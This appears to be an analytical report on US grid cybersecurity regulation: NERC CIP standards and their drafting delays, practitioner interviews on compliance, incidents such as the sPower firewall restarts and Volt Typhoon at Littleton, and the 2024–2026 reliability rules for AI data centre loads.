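A NERC review team warned about coordinated attacks of this kind in October 2022, and NERC developed CIP-003-11 from the team's recommendations, without a FERC directive. The standard requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and similar information in transit, and detect malicious traffic to and from sites with low-impact systems. The version now in force requires them to look for malicious traffic only in suppliers' remote access. FERC expects the changes to make it harder for an intruder to use a small site as a route into a more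 important one.

These protections are modest, and so is the cost of the paperwork, which FERC (2026) estimates at about $15,000 per company over three years. That estimate excludes the equipment and the staff to monitor it. Two individuals objected to the standard. Tammer Haddad wanted a faster start and shared security services for small utilities. He also argued that threat assessments go out of date quickly and should be repeated regularly. Michael Ravnitzky asked for a study of how an attacker might use small sites to affect the wider grid. FERC declined to order one, mainly because NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) and other work already covered the subject.

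Haddad's point about stale assessments has some merit here, because the review team reported in 2022 and utilities do not have to comply until July 2029.

### Where the time goes

The table divides each delay into drafting (from FERC's order to NERC's filing), FERC's review, and the implementation period between approval and the first date a company must comply. Months are rounded.

| Standard | FERC's order | NERC's filing | FERC's approval | First enforcement | Drafting + review + implementation, in months |
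|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-014-1, physical security | 7 March 2014 | 23 May 2014 | 20 November 2014 | 1 October 2015 | 3 + 6 + 10 = 19 |
| CIP-013-1, suppliers | 21 July 2016 | 26 September 2017 | 18 October 2018 | 1 October 2020 | 14 + 13 + 23 = 50 |
| CIP-015-1, internal monitoring | 19 January 2023 | 24 June 2024 | 26 June 2025 | 1 October 2028 | 17 + 12 + 39 = 68 |
| CIP-014-4, revised physical security | 15 December 2022 (study only) | 16 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 1 October 2028 | 43 + 2 + 25 = 70 |
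| CIP-003-11, low-impact systems | None; NERC review in October 2022 | 20 December 2024 | 19 March 2026 | 1 July 2029 | 26 + 15 + 39 = about 80 |

These figures leave out the time FERC took to act after each attack. FERC issued the Metcalf directive 11 months after the shooting, but Order No. 887 came 25 months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack.

Repeated ballots account for much of the drafting time for CIP-014-4. The drafting team formed in November 2023 and hoped to get the standard to NERC's board by the end of 2024. The standard went through four drafts, each with a comment period of about 45 days. The gaps between drafts were longer. Seven months passed between the end of voting on the second draft and the release of the third, and another eight before the fourth. The final ballot passed in June 2026 with 80 per cent of the weighted vote.

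FERC's review took a year or more for three of the standards. FERC has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, and it took nine months just to publish its proposal on CIP-003-11. The review can be much quicker when nobody objects, as with CIP-014-4.

Implementation is the longest stage for most of these standards. A company that has to monitor its internal networks must choose, fund and buy equipment, install it without disrupting a working control system, and train people to interpret the alerts. Some of that time is unavoidable, especially when hundreds of utilities need the same few specialists. But a long implementation period also lets companies postpone costs, and the dates alone don't show how much of the time they need.

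Because of these periods, faster regulators would not always bring earlier protection. Ampyx Cyber shows that FERC could have approved CIP-015-2 as late as mid-2028 without changing any of its deadlines, because those deadlines depended on the schedule for CIP-015-1. Even if NERC had drafted CIP-015-1 in half the time, with the same review and implementation periods, the first deadline would still have come almost five years after FERC's order.

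CIP-014-1 was faster than CIP-015 at every stage. FERC set a 90-day deadline under public pressure from Congress, and NERC shortened its usual comment and ballot periods. The industry approved the first draft within weeks. The standard also applied only to owners of large transmission substations, and it first required a study, which most owners could do with engineers and software they already had. CIP-015 applies to many more systems, and companies have to install new technology before they can comply.

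The first version also omitted a lot, including how to carry out the risk assessment. The correction will have taken 70 months, more than three times as long as the original standard took. The quick version was probably still worth having, because owners of critical substations had security plans years before a more precise text could have passed. Careful drafting also does not guarantee precision, as the argument over CIP-015 showed.

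### Virtual machines and cloud services

Old wording can also hold back security when there has been no attack. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes standards built around physical devices and traditional perimeters. A company identified its programmable devices, drew a boundary around their network, and recorded the software on each one.

This works badly when one physical server runs several virtual computers. Suppose one virtual computer monitors circuit breakers and another handles staff training. They have separate operating systems but share a processor and memory, and either may move to another server when the first is busy. The old wording left unclear whether the training system needed the same protection as the breaker monitor, and where the perimeter ran inside a single machine. A cautious company would buy separate servers to avoid an argument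 with an auditor, but it then lost benefits such as easier recovery when a server fails.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the March order that approved 11 revised standards, removes much of this difficulty. The new definitions include "virtual cyber asset" for the virtual computer, "shared cyber infrastructure" for the hardware under it, and "management interface" for the controls that administer them. The management interface needs its own protection because an intruder who reached it might be able to alter or switch off every virtual computer on the server. Companies can also use security models that do not depend on a single perimeter, and can track changes without relying only on a fixed baseline for each device.

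Companies do not have to adopt virtualization. They can start using the new rules early, 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect in May 2026, and otherwise must comply from July 2028. NERC began Project 2016-02 in 2016, so the change will have taken about 12 years.

Some devices will still be unable to meet every requirement. Utilities gave FERC the examples of satellite clocks and door control panels. Under the old procedure, a company with an exception for one door panel needed new approval to add another of the same kind. The new rules drop that step. NERC's first annual report to FERC on how companies use the new exceptions is not due until mid-2029, a year after compliance becomes mandatory.

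The March order did not cover cloud services, where a company rents computing from an outside provider. GE Vernova, an equipment manufacturer, asked FERC to address them, but FERC ruled the question outside the scope of the proceeding. FERC had asked the industry about both virtualization and the cloud in 2020. The cloud is harder to fit into the standards because the utility controls neither the building nor the provider's staff. A utility can show an auditor its own server room and employees' background checks, but a cloud provider may spread the utility's data across several sites and will not let every customer vet its engineers.

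NERC is considering a separate set of standards, known as the "100 series", for such services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes it as a more flexible framework that would run in parallel with the existing standards. Its details could affect how companies prepare for audits and what they demand in contracts with suppliers.

Waiting for these rules has risks. In a hypothetical case from NERC's industry survey, a large utility cancels a cloud security service while it waits for guidance, and an intruder then stays undetected in its network for more than 200 days. But in another of NERC's scenarios, an attacker uses a cloud account with badly configured permissions to disconnect 1,500 megawatts of solar power. A hasty rule could prevent the first kind of attack while making the second more likely.

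### The 2026 roadmap

NERC wrote its roadmap to find out whether the CIP standards still provided enough basic protection. In July 2025, it asked the industry to rank 34 risks, from ransomware to drones. NERC staff then narrowed the list to 22 and scored each for likelihood, possible impact on the grid, and the strength of existing protections.

The main finding is that most operational technology on the grid now lies outside the medium- and high-impact categories. NERC writes that the stronger protections for those categories cover a smaller share of grid assets than ten years ago, and that the share is still shrinking. One reason is that many new wind, solar and battery plants are small, and companies often operate them remotely. Some fall outside the definition of the bulk electric system, so the CIP standards do not apply to them, even though NERC has begun to register their owners.

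NERC gives no percentage for this finding. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, described the part not covered more cautiously as "a growing portion" of operational technology. A count of equipment would also be a poor measure of how much of the grid an attacker could disrupt, because one high-impact control centre may matter more than hundreds of small sites. The finding is still worrying because attacks could be coordinated, and the number of weakly protected sites would then matter a great deal.

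The risk scores need similar caution. NERC acknowledges that its method was essentially qualitative and that it often lacked objective data on how widely companies had adopted particular protections. The industry's rankings closely matched those of NERC's staff, which is mildly reassuring, but the two groups work together regularly and may overlook the same risks.

In the near term, NERC recommends giving its cloud project higher priority and studying encryption for control traffic on public telecommunications networks. CIP-012 protects data only between control centres, so the link from a substation to its control centre may carry unencrypted commands over a telephone company's lines. The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which US agencies attribute to China, has shown that state-backed attackers can get into such companies. For the longer term, NERC recommends examining whether low-impact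 systems need more of the basic protections, including equipment inventories and regular patching.

The roadmap also recommends mandatory multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems. CIP-003-11 requires authentication but only suggests that it be multi-factor. NERC had therefore recommended something stronger before FERC approved that standard in March 2026, and more than three years before utilities would have to comply with it. The roadmap sets no dates for its recommendations. If a multi-factor requirement took as long as CIP-015-1, counting from January 2026, the first utilities would have to comply in about September 2031.

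## What studies show about compliance and actual security

Most of the evidence on whether the CIP standards work comes from people who have to follow them. Researchers have also compared the standards with other guidance, and the electricity industry with other industries. None of these methods directly tests whether an attacker could get into a control system.

### Why security is hard to measure

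The lack of reported blackouts caused by hackers in the United States is weak evidence that the CIP standards worked. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that cyber incidents had reportedly never caused a power cut in the country. By then, compliance with the CIP standards had been audited for ten years. Suppose the yearly chance of such a blackout was 5 per cent without the standards and 2 per cent with them. The chance of a decade without a blackout would be 60 per cent without the standards and 82 per cent with them, so a clean record would be likely either way.

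Estimates of what an attack could do are also poor. GAO found that the Department of Energy's assessment relied on a model covering only part of the grid, as it existed around 1980. *Creating a More Secure and Resilient Power System*, a 2021 National Academies chapter, explains that utilities have standard measures for supply interruptions but none for resilience, meaning how well the grid prepares for, withstands and recovers from an attack. Utilities therefore have no simple statistical way to show how much a particular investment improves resilience.

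Violation records don't show whether the standards improve security, because NERC and FERC have kept the details of CIP cases secret since 2020 and because a company that checks more carefully reports more violations. There is also no similar grid without such rules to use as a comparison. The American utilities outside the CIP standards are mostly small local distributors, and a comparison with the years before 2008 would mix the effect of the standards with changes in equipment and attackers.

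The fixed thresholds for impact ratings could provide a better comparison. Researchers could hire the same testers to attack a random sample of substations just above and just below the 3,000-point threshold. These substations have similar equipment but must meet different requirements. The comparison would be imperfect because some owners protect both kinds of site in the same way, and others may have designed a site to stay below the threshold. The owners would also have to agree to the tests and would probably want to keep the results secret.

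| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | How companies respond to the standards, and which rules cause trouble | Whether their systems are harder to attack |
| Comparisons with other guidance | Subjects that the standards leave out | Whether companies deal with those subjects anyway |
| Comparisons between industries | Whether regulated industries seem to do better | Whether regulation is the reason |
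| Violation and audit records | Which duties companies fail to carry out | How many failures nobody found |
| Accounts of intrusions | How one company's defences failed | How often similar defences worked |

### What 22 practitioners said

Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States who had implemented, audited or drafted CIP standards, or advised utilities on them. They presented the results in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* at ACM CCS, a computer security conference, in October 2025. They found participants through LinkedIn, mailing lists for grid administrators and personal contacts, and asked everyone they reached to pass the invitation on. Participants were unpaid and had an average of 15 years' experience with the standards.

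Most people in the sample had done more than one job. Nineteen had implemented the standards, 11 had drafted them, 10 had worked as consultants and 8 as auditors. None had worked only as an auditor.

One researcher held all the interviews online between May and July 2024, each lasting about an hour. The questions covered planning, implementation, incident reporting, audits, penalties and the drafting of standards, and the interviewer skipped any that did not fit a participant's experience. Two researchers separately sorted the answers into themes and agreed closely, with an average agreement score of 0.91. They found no new themes after the 14th interview.

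All 22 participants said the standards were important and gave the industry a security baseline. Seventeen considered fines essential. One of them recalled that the $10 million penalty, which he attributed to Duke, had caught other utilities' attention. But 12 participants thought penalties did not deter companies enough, and seven said the effect depended on a company's size. Twelve said praise from an auditor meant little without a tangible benefit.

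The complaints were much more varied. The table gives the number of participants who raised each one.

| Complaint | Participants |
|---|---|
| The rules do not make clear which incidents to report | 22 |
| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
| Detailed rules do not suit every utility | 18 |
| Utilities lack the money or staff to implement the standards | 18 |
| Reaching agreement on a new standard is slow | 17 |
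| Detailed rules can become outdated and lead to insecure practices | 16 |
| Audits take staff away from operations and maintenance | 16 |
| Some auditors know office IT but not operational technology | 16 |
| Rules that state only an objective are hard to implement | 14 |
| The standards tolerate no errors | 14 |
| Audit preparation costs more effort than its security value justifies | 10 |
| Distrust of the authorities discourages incident reports | 8 |

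The complaint about incident reports concerns the duty to report attempted compromises. A utility may see hundreds or thousands of suspicious events a day, and participants disagreed about whether a failed login or a rejected door badge should count as an attempt. If the utility reports everything, the authorities cannot find the serious cases, but if it reports very little, they may miss an attack on several companies at once. A utility must report an actual compromise within an hour of confirming it. One participant pointed out that many utilities have nobody watching for alerts at night, and that the people who would write the report are busy stopping the attack.

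Participants complained about both detailed and general rules. CIP-007 requires passwords of at least eight characters with three types of character. One participant objected that this rules out passphrases, which are longer but simpler, although one with a capital letter and a number would pass. CIP-013 is more general and requires each utility to write its own plan for supplier risk. One participant said that NERC was finding many utilities that had not put such a plan into practice. Seven participants said that small utilities want step-by-step instructions because they cannot afford to develop their own solutions.

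The standards require perfect compliance, so even a careful utility can commit violations. Suppose a utility has to check 2,000 devices for patches every 35 days, or about 20,000 checks a year. If it does 99.9 per cent of them on time, it still commits about 20 violations. Most would probably end as compliance exceptions without a fine, but the utility would still have to document, report and fix each one.

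### What they wanted to change

Fifteen participants wanted NERC to update old, overly detailed rules. Fourteen wanted fewer audits for companies that had done well in the past. Regional entities already do this to some extent, because they consider a company's internal controls when they plan audits. Thirteen wanted more time for tasks such as patching and reviewing logs, which would reduce the number of violations but leave some known flaws unfixed for longer. Ten wanted NERC to judge a company's security as a whole instead of pursuing every small lapse.

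Sahin and colleagues propose that each standard state an objective and offer optional detailed steps for reaching it. A small utility could follow the steps, while a large one could choose another equally effective method. Auditors would judge the result. In theory this would suit both, though a cautious utility might follow the optional steps anyway to avoid an argument with its auditor.

They also recommend better training for auditors, audits that concentrate on the most dangerous weaknesses, quicker interim guidance, and software that collects evidence automatically. One author works for Dragos, a security company that owns NP-View, which the paper cites as an example of promising software. The software proposal may still be right, since 12 participants also wanted simpler ways to gather evidence.

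The study has some important limits, most of which Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. The sample is small, comes mainly from the researchers' professional networks, and consists mostly of people who implement the standards. The interviewer asked mostly about problems, so a long list of complaints does not prove that the burdens outweigh the benefits. Participants who did not mention a problem may not have thought of it. Nobody inspected their companies' equipment. The interviews are much better evidence of how the standards cause frustration than of how well they protect the grid.

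### Capture and expertise

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. It is easy to suspect in the CIP process because volunteers from the industry draft the standards and companies vote on them. Four of Sahin and colleagues' interviewees described conflicts of interest on drafting teams. One said that representatives of small utilities had joined some teams just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard. Another recalled that suppliers, who have their own interests, made up most of the team that worked on virtualization.

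In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg, who have studied the standards closely, argue that people develop expert knowledge partly through political disputes over regulation, and that this knowledge reflects the values of those involved. They reject the usual assumption of people who worry about capture, which is that the expertise already exists within the industry and the government has to borrow it, at the risk of accepting the industry's preferences as well.

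In the early 2000s, power engineers knew how the grid behaved when equipment failed and computer security specialists knew how attackers behaved, but few people in industry or government knew both subjects well. Writing and implementing the CIP standards forced the two groups to work together, and they developed expertise that neither had before. According to Sahin and colleagues, this work helped bridge the divide between office IT and operational technology, although conflicts remain between security and the practical demands of running a grid.

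The history of CIP-002 fits this account. FERC and Michael Assante pressed engineers to consider an intruder who could misuse many devices at once, and the industry later wrote thresholds that factored in shared control systems. FERC had no accepted method to impose in 2008, but the utilities might not have written the thresholds without its pressure.

But people can develop new expertise and still use it in their employers' interests. The low rating for blackstart generators shows how hard it is to tell when this is happening. One of the drafters in the 2024 interviews argued that the cost of compliance would put such plants out of business and make the grid less reliable. This is a serious technical concern, but the low rating also saves the owners money. An official who knew little about blackstart plants could not easily judge whether the drafting team had chosen the lightest rule its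 members could get or one that went only as far as the grid could safely tolerate.

If Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg are right, letting FERC rewrite standards would not be enough to prevent capture. FERC would also need staff who had learned how control systems work in practice, perhaps by taking part in audits. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's history shows that the existing process produced useful knowledge, but it cannot show that this required giving the industry so much control over the wording of the standards. Engineers on loan to a government laboratory might have learned the same things.

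Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg also studied the effects of the standards. *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, a project page from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), explains that they and a colleague sought interviews and survey responses from technical experts, compliance officers and regulators in the United States and abroad. The Department of Homeland Security funded the work. The researchers promised participants anonymity and kept the questions very general to avoid collecting sensitive information, so they could not check whether a particular protection worked.

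Summarising the study's results in a talk, *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks*, Clark-Ginsberg (2019) said that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks but not all of them, and might at times have made risks worse. Sahin and colleagues cite only the study's favourable findings, but the standards could plausibly have increased some risks. For example, if an owner withdraws a blackstart generator to avoid the cost of the standards, the remaining generators may be better protected, but the grid has fewer with which to restart after a blackout.

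### Comparisons with other industries and other guidance

In *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) compared several industries that the US government considers critical, including electricity, pipelines and finance. They interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers and studied public documents. In most of these industries, the government relies on partnerships with private companies, with varying amounts of regulation.

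Researchers found that policy worked best where cyberattacks threatened a company's own operations and regulators put pressure on it. The nature of competition within the industry also mattered. A company that would lose its own business in an attack has a reason to spend on security without being told to. Regulation matters more when other people would bear much of the damage, as in a cascading blackout.

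This is some of the best evidence that regulatory pressure helps, because it does not come only from people who work under the CIP standards. But the comparison covers few industries, and they differ in many ways. Electricity companies face both a threat to their operations and strong regulation, so the comparison cannot easily separate the two effects. Atkins and Lawson also emphasise trust and long relationships between companies and their government agencies. *Integration of Effort* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) calls the government's current approach flawed and proposes working more closely with a relatively small number of the most important companies, in ways that suit each industry.

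GAO looked for gaps in the text of the CIP standards by comparing them with the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide that divides security into five functions. In the two functions that cover identifying what needs protection and protecting it, GAO found that the standards fully addressed one category, access control, and substantially addressed two others. They partially addressed seven and did not address two.

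A gap of this kind does not always make a control system easier to attack. The two missing categories, a company's business environment and its risk management strategy, affect technical controls such as firewall settings only indirectly. The partial coverage of data security and protective technology was more worrying. GAO's comparison could not show what utilities did voluntarily, or how well they implemented the standards' requirements.

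GAO more directly criticized the threshold for the full set of requirements, which Federal Times' *Is there a plan to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks* (2019) identified as 1,500 megawatts for power stations. FERC had approved this threshold without analyzing coordinated attacks on targets in different places. An attacker who shut down three 1,000-megawatt plants at once would remove 3,000 megawatts, although none of the plants would meet the threshold. GAO added that responding could be harder than after an attack on a single area, because the necessary people and equipment might be spread over a wide area.

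FERC agreed with both criticisms, asked for public comments in June 2020, and finished reviewing them three years later. GAO now considers both recommendations implemented, the one about NIST because FERC ordered internal network monitoring, and the one about coordinated attacks because FERC approved CIP-003-11 in March 2026. FERC kept the existing threshold but approved more protections below it. Companies do not have to comply with CIP-003-11 until July 2029, so those protections may not yet be in place across the grid. A third recommendation, for the Department of Energy to write a full national plan on grid cybersecurity, was still open in March 2026, and the department had no date for finishing the plan.

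### The firewalls that kept restarting

On 5 March 2019, an attacker repeatedly forced firewalls at an American wind and solar company to restart. Each restart cut communications for less than five minutes, but the restarts continued for about ten hours. During the interruptions, the company's control centre lost contact with some of its power plants. The plants kept running and no customers lost power. NERC described the incident that September without naming the company, which E&E News later identified as Utah-based sPower.

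The attacker used a known flaw in the firewalls' web interface. The manufacturer had already released a fix, but the company had not installed it.

The CIP standards applied to the company but required very little of it. NERC described both the control centre and the plants as low impact, so the company had to have policies and an incident response plan but did not have to patch on a schedule. The rule on controlling electronic access to low-impact sites did not take effect until January 2020, and it would not have required the company to fix the flaw either.

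If the sites had been medium impact, the patching deadlines in CIP-007 would have applied. The company might have missed them or chosen a weak alternative to the patch, but it would at least have had to notice the problem. NERC later advised companies to keep their firewalls up to date and connect fewer devices directly to the internet. It could not penalize a low-impact company for ignoring the advice on patching, and in 2026 it still cannot, although its roadmap recommends considering a patching requirement.

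### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

In November 2023 the FBI warned the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, that hackers were in its network. Dragos investigated, found that the hackers had been there for more than 300 days, and linked them to Volt Typhoon. US agencies describe Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state-backed group that breaks into infrastructure networks so it can disrupt them in a future crisis.

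The hackers stole information about how the utility operated its equipment and how its part of the grid was laid out, which could help someone plan a later attack, but they did not cut off anyone's power. According to the utility's general manager, they got in through a firewall with a known flaw. The manufacturer had released a fix, but the contractor that maintained the utility's computers had not installed it.

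The CIP standards probably did not apply to Littleton's utility, which distributes electricity to the town and neighbouring Boxborough, home to about 15,000 residents between them. NERC generally requires a distribution utility to register only if its peak demand is more than 75 megawatts or if it owns certain equipment that the wider grid relies on. Even a registered distributor comes under the CIP standards only for particular equipment, such as a control system that can automatically disconnect at least 300 megawatts of demand. A utility of Littleton's size is very unlikely to have such a system.

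For a medium-impact system, the standards would have required the utility to address the patch promptly, keep records of logins, and protect sensitive information about the system. Those rules would have given it more chances to keep the hackers out or find them. But the standards do not cover an ordinary office network unless it holds protected information or controls access to protected systems, so a larger utility could comply fully and still have an intruder in its email.

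Littleton alone was not important to the wider grid, which is why Congress left local distribution to the states. A foreign government may still have found it useful for learning how American utilities work and practising getting into their networks. If the same group had access to many small utilities, it could also cause widespread harm without touching anything the CIP standards protect.

### A higher minimum

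The claim that the standards raised the minimum level of security is well supported for medium- and high-impact systems. Even practitioners who complained at length about the standards agreed on this point. Tom Alrich, a consultant and blogger who is one of the regime's more persistent critics, writes in *How can we effectively regulate grid security* that the standards have undoubtedly helped to make the bulk electric system much more secure. Most of these people earn a living from the standards, but some are critics who would gain attention by saying the opposite.

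The text of the rules also makes the claim plausible. In 2008, more than two-thirds of the separate companies in NERC's survey said they owned no critical assets, so the rules required almost nothing of them. Today an auditor can ask the owner of a medium-impact substation for dated records of its patches and logins. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues argue that regular audits create habits that voluntary standards alone do not, even when the technical advice is much the same. A utility is more likely to check for patches if it knows an auditor will later ask for the records.

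Ellis (2014), in *Regulating Cybersecurity*, asked whether the much-criticised standards might be a secret success. Much of the evidence that could answer the question is confidential. FERC's own audits have found most protections in order, but they cover only a few companies a year. Public evidence is too limited to show how much the standards reduce the chance of a successful attack.

The claim is weaker for low-impact systems, as the sPower case shows, and does not hold for utilities the standards don't cover. Low-impact systems make up a growing part of the grid, so average protection across all the equipment an attacker could reach may fall even as the minimum for large substations rises.

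### Time lost to paperwork

The standards take up time that skilled people could spend on other work. One participant in the 2024 interviews knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year's work for one person. Nine participants described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers. One participant plays a hostile auditor, then a friendly one who gets people to say more than they should. Six participants mentioned the cost of hiring consultants to prepare for an audit or to cover for staff who were busy with it.

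The financial burden of compliance looks small. FERC estimates that paperwork costs $64 million a year, about 0.013 per cent of the industry's annual revenue, which Sahin and colleagues put at nearly $500 billion. That estimate probably leaves out much of the spending on rehearsal and outside advice, though the industry as a whole could afford even ten times as much. But the industry is short of people who understand both control systems and security, and a utility with two such people loses half its expertise when one of them spends a month on an audit.

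Some of this paperwork is useful. A company cannot patch a device it has forgotten it owns, so it needs an accurate list of equipment whether or not an auditor asks for one. Rehearsing answers is much harder to justify. Patch records fall somewhere in between. One participant complained that suppliers often fail to say which updates concern security, so staff have to sort through them all within 35 days and document the work. He called this probably the biggest waste of time in the standards. The sorting is partly necessary, but suppliers could do it once for everyone.

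Whether paperwork has reduced security depends on what the companies would have done without the standards. If a utility's security budget is fixed, time spent on compliance evidence reduces the time available for protection. But supporters of the standards, whose view CISAC presents alongside the critics', argue that the rules brought more money and attention to security. A manager who would have refused to pay for a voluntary monitoring system may pay for a mandatory one. In that case, the utility can waste a good part of its compliance budget and still be safer than before.

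Alrich is more pessimistic, arguing that the problems with the standards are getting worse and that within a few years people might see them as doing more harm than good. The practitioners interviewed in 2024 had not reached that conclusion, although ten of them thought audit preparation took more effort than it was worth. The danger Alrich describes is real for managers who treat a clean audit as proof of security. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports on George Mason University research that found a similar confusion in US policy for other kinds of physical equipment, where compliance had become a substitute for safety.

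Reading the rules carefully can also reveal problems that no audit would find. Sahin and colleagues describe a study in which Stevens and colleagues searched three security standards, including CIP-007, for weaknesses that might remain even if an organisation complied. They found 148 potential problems, and industry experts confirmed 49 of them.

### State-backed attackers

There is little reason to believe that the CIP standards can stop a determined foreign intelligence service. *Impact Assessment of Hypothesized Cyberattacks on Interconnected Bulk Power Systems* (2018) warned that substations that complied with the standards were still at risk from malware such as Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have used against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet exploited flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about, and installing every patch on time does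 not protect a utility against flaws that have no patch.

Volt Typhoon often uses stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on a victim's computers, so there may be no malicious file to detect. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Multi-factor authentication would make the stolen passwords less useful, and internal monitoring might reveal unusual activity on an administrator's account. The standard requiring such monitoring does not apply until October 2028, and it excludes low-impact systems.

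The National Academies found in 2021 that both standards and industry spending favoured preventing attacks over detecting them, responding to them and recovering from them. This is a poor balance against an attacker who has the resources to keep trying until something works. The CIP standards do require response and recovery plans at more important sites, and separate control systems can limit what one intruder reaches. Against a foreign government, these measures may matter more than a stronger perimeter, because they reduce the damage after a break-in.

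The standards also do not specify how capable an attacker a utility must withstand, although Entergy proposed adding this requirement before FERC approved the first version. Nuclear power plants, which a different federal agency regulates, must defend against an adversary that the government defines. An auditor at an ordinary power station can check whether the owner has followed the CIP standards, but not whether the station's defences would hold against the group that breached Littleton.

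## Grid reliability rules reach AI data centres, 2024 to 2026

NERC's registry lists companies that produce, carry or manage electricity. It has had no category for companies that only consume it, so even an AI data centre that uses as much power as a city has generally had no duties under the reliability standards. NERC began to change this after groups of data centres suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid.

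### How a data centre disturbs the grid

When lightning or a fallen branch short-circuits a power line, the voltage nearby dips for a fraction of a second until protective equipment disconnects the line. Most customers notice only a flicker of the lights, but a dip can crash a server, so data centres have *uninterruptible power supplies*, which switch the servers to batteries almost instantly. This protects each site, but if many sites switch at the same moment, hundreds of megawatts of demand disappear while power stations keep producing as much as before. Frequency and voltage rise, and if they rise far enough, generators may disconnect too.

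NERC's January 2025 incident review describes a sudden loss of data centre demand. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the Eastern Interconnection led to six faults in succession. According to POWER Magazine, a trade publication, about 1,500 MW of this demand disconnected almost simultaneously, and the grid's frequency briefly rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047. Some power supplies count voltage dips, and after several in quick succession they keep the servers on backup power until staff reconnect them to the grid by hand.

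Frequency rose only slightly and no blackout followed. NERC worried more about the amount of demand lost. Operators routinely prepare to lose a 1,500 MW power station, but they had little experience of losing that much demand without warning.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when roughly 3,800 MW of data centre demand dropped in the area served by Dominion, a utility based in Virginia. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, notes that protective equipment had cleared the original fault as expected. The data centres' reaction to the fault caused the disturbance.

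AI training can also make demand swing when nothing is wrong on the grid. Thousands of processors work in step, so power use drops when they all pause to save their progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, cites a report that demand from even an early, fairly small cluster could swing by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second. Some operators keep demand steady by running meaningless calculations during the pauses, which can waste tens of millions of dollars' worth of energy a year at a gigawatt site.

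### From a task force to a federal order

NERC set up a Large Loads Task Force in August 2024. In September 2025 it sent registered entities a Level 2 alert, which recommended precautions and asked how prepared they were. Based on their answers, NERC reported that companies "generally did not have sufficient processes, procedures, or methods" for the risks.

In March 2026 the task force found several serious risks that the companies on NERC's registry could not adequately address, and it recommended registering the large loads themselves. A utility can ask a data centre how its power supplies will react to a voltage dip, but if the data centre refuses to answer, NERC has no authority over it.

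On 4 May, NERC also published a voluntary guideline on large loads and issued a *Level 3 alert*, its most urgent kind, with seven "essential actions" on subjects such as modelling, commissioning and protection. The alert applied to utilities and other companies already on the registry. They had to acknowledge it within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

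Sources disagree about whether the seven actions were mandatory. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026), a presentation by the grid operator PJM, describes them as actions that companies must implement. IFP writes that the alert created only a duty to report. IFP's reading fits the law better, because section 215 sets penalties for violating approved standards, and an alert is not a standard.

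NERC had already promised to file its first standards for computational loads by the end of 2026. FERC's order of 16 July, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), made that deadline legally binding because FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC let NERC work in two phases, with "essential actions" first, and asked for a plan for the second phase by 1 March 2027. It left NERC to set the size threshold and the duties.

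The first phase then moved quickly for NERC. NERC posted drafts on 19 August, held the first ballots in September and completed the final ballot by mid-October. According to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, it submitted its proposal to FERC in November, at least a month before the deadline. NERC had accepted the project in March, so the work took about eight months, compared with 17 months to draft the standard on internal network monitoring.

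The drafting team saved time by adapting existing requirements for power stations and transmission companies to data centres. It postponed technical details that were still in dispute.

### Who would have to register

Many summaries of the rules describe a draft that NERC has since replaced. In April, NERC proposed a single category, the "computational load entity", with low thresholds (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). In August, NERC split the category in two and raised the thresholds. The August thresholds were still in place when the standards passed their final ballot (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

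| | April draft | August draft, kept at the October ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Computational load entity | Computational load owner and computational load operator |
| Minimum demand | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Minimum connection voltage | 60 kV | 100 kV |
| Computing equipment | More than 1 MW | The site's main contents |

The definition covers AI training and use, cryptocurrency mining, and other data centre computing. Separating owners from operators makes sense because one company may own a site that another runs, and each would then answer for the part it controls.

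The later draft's thresholds exclude some sizeable sites from registration. A 60 MW data centre connected at 69 kV would have had to register under the April draft but not under the later one, and the same is true of a group of 45 MW sites, even if one company controls them all from the same room. The CIP standards have a similar weakness with small power plants. But NERC's working group had some reason to concentrate on big sites. *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the group as saying that several 100 MW loads may have less impact than one 500 MW load.

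### What the first standards require

NERC's August package contained three new standards and revisions to two existing ones on connecting facilities to the grid. The table lists the main duties in the new standards as Meier summarised them, though the filed versions may differ in detail.

| Standard | Data centre owners and operators | Grid companies |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001, connection and modelling | Supply data on how the site reacts to disturbances and what its computers do; update it at least every 13 months; show that the models match the installed equipment | Set connection requirements; study new sites and major changes |
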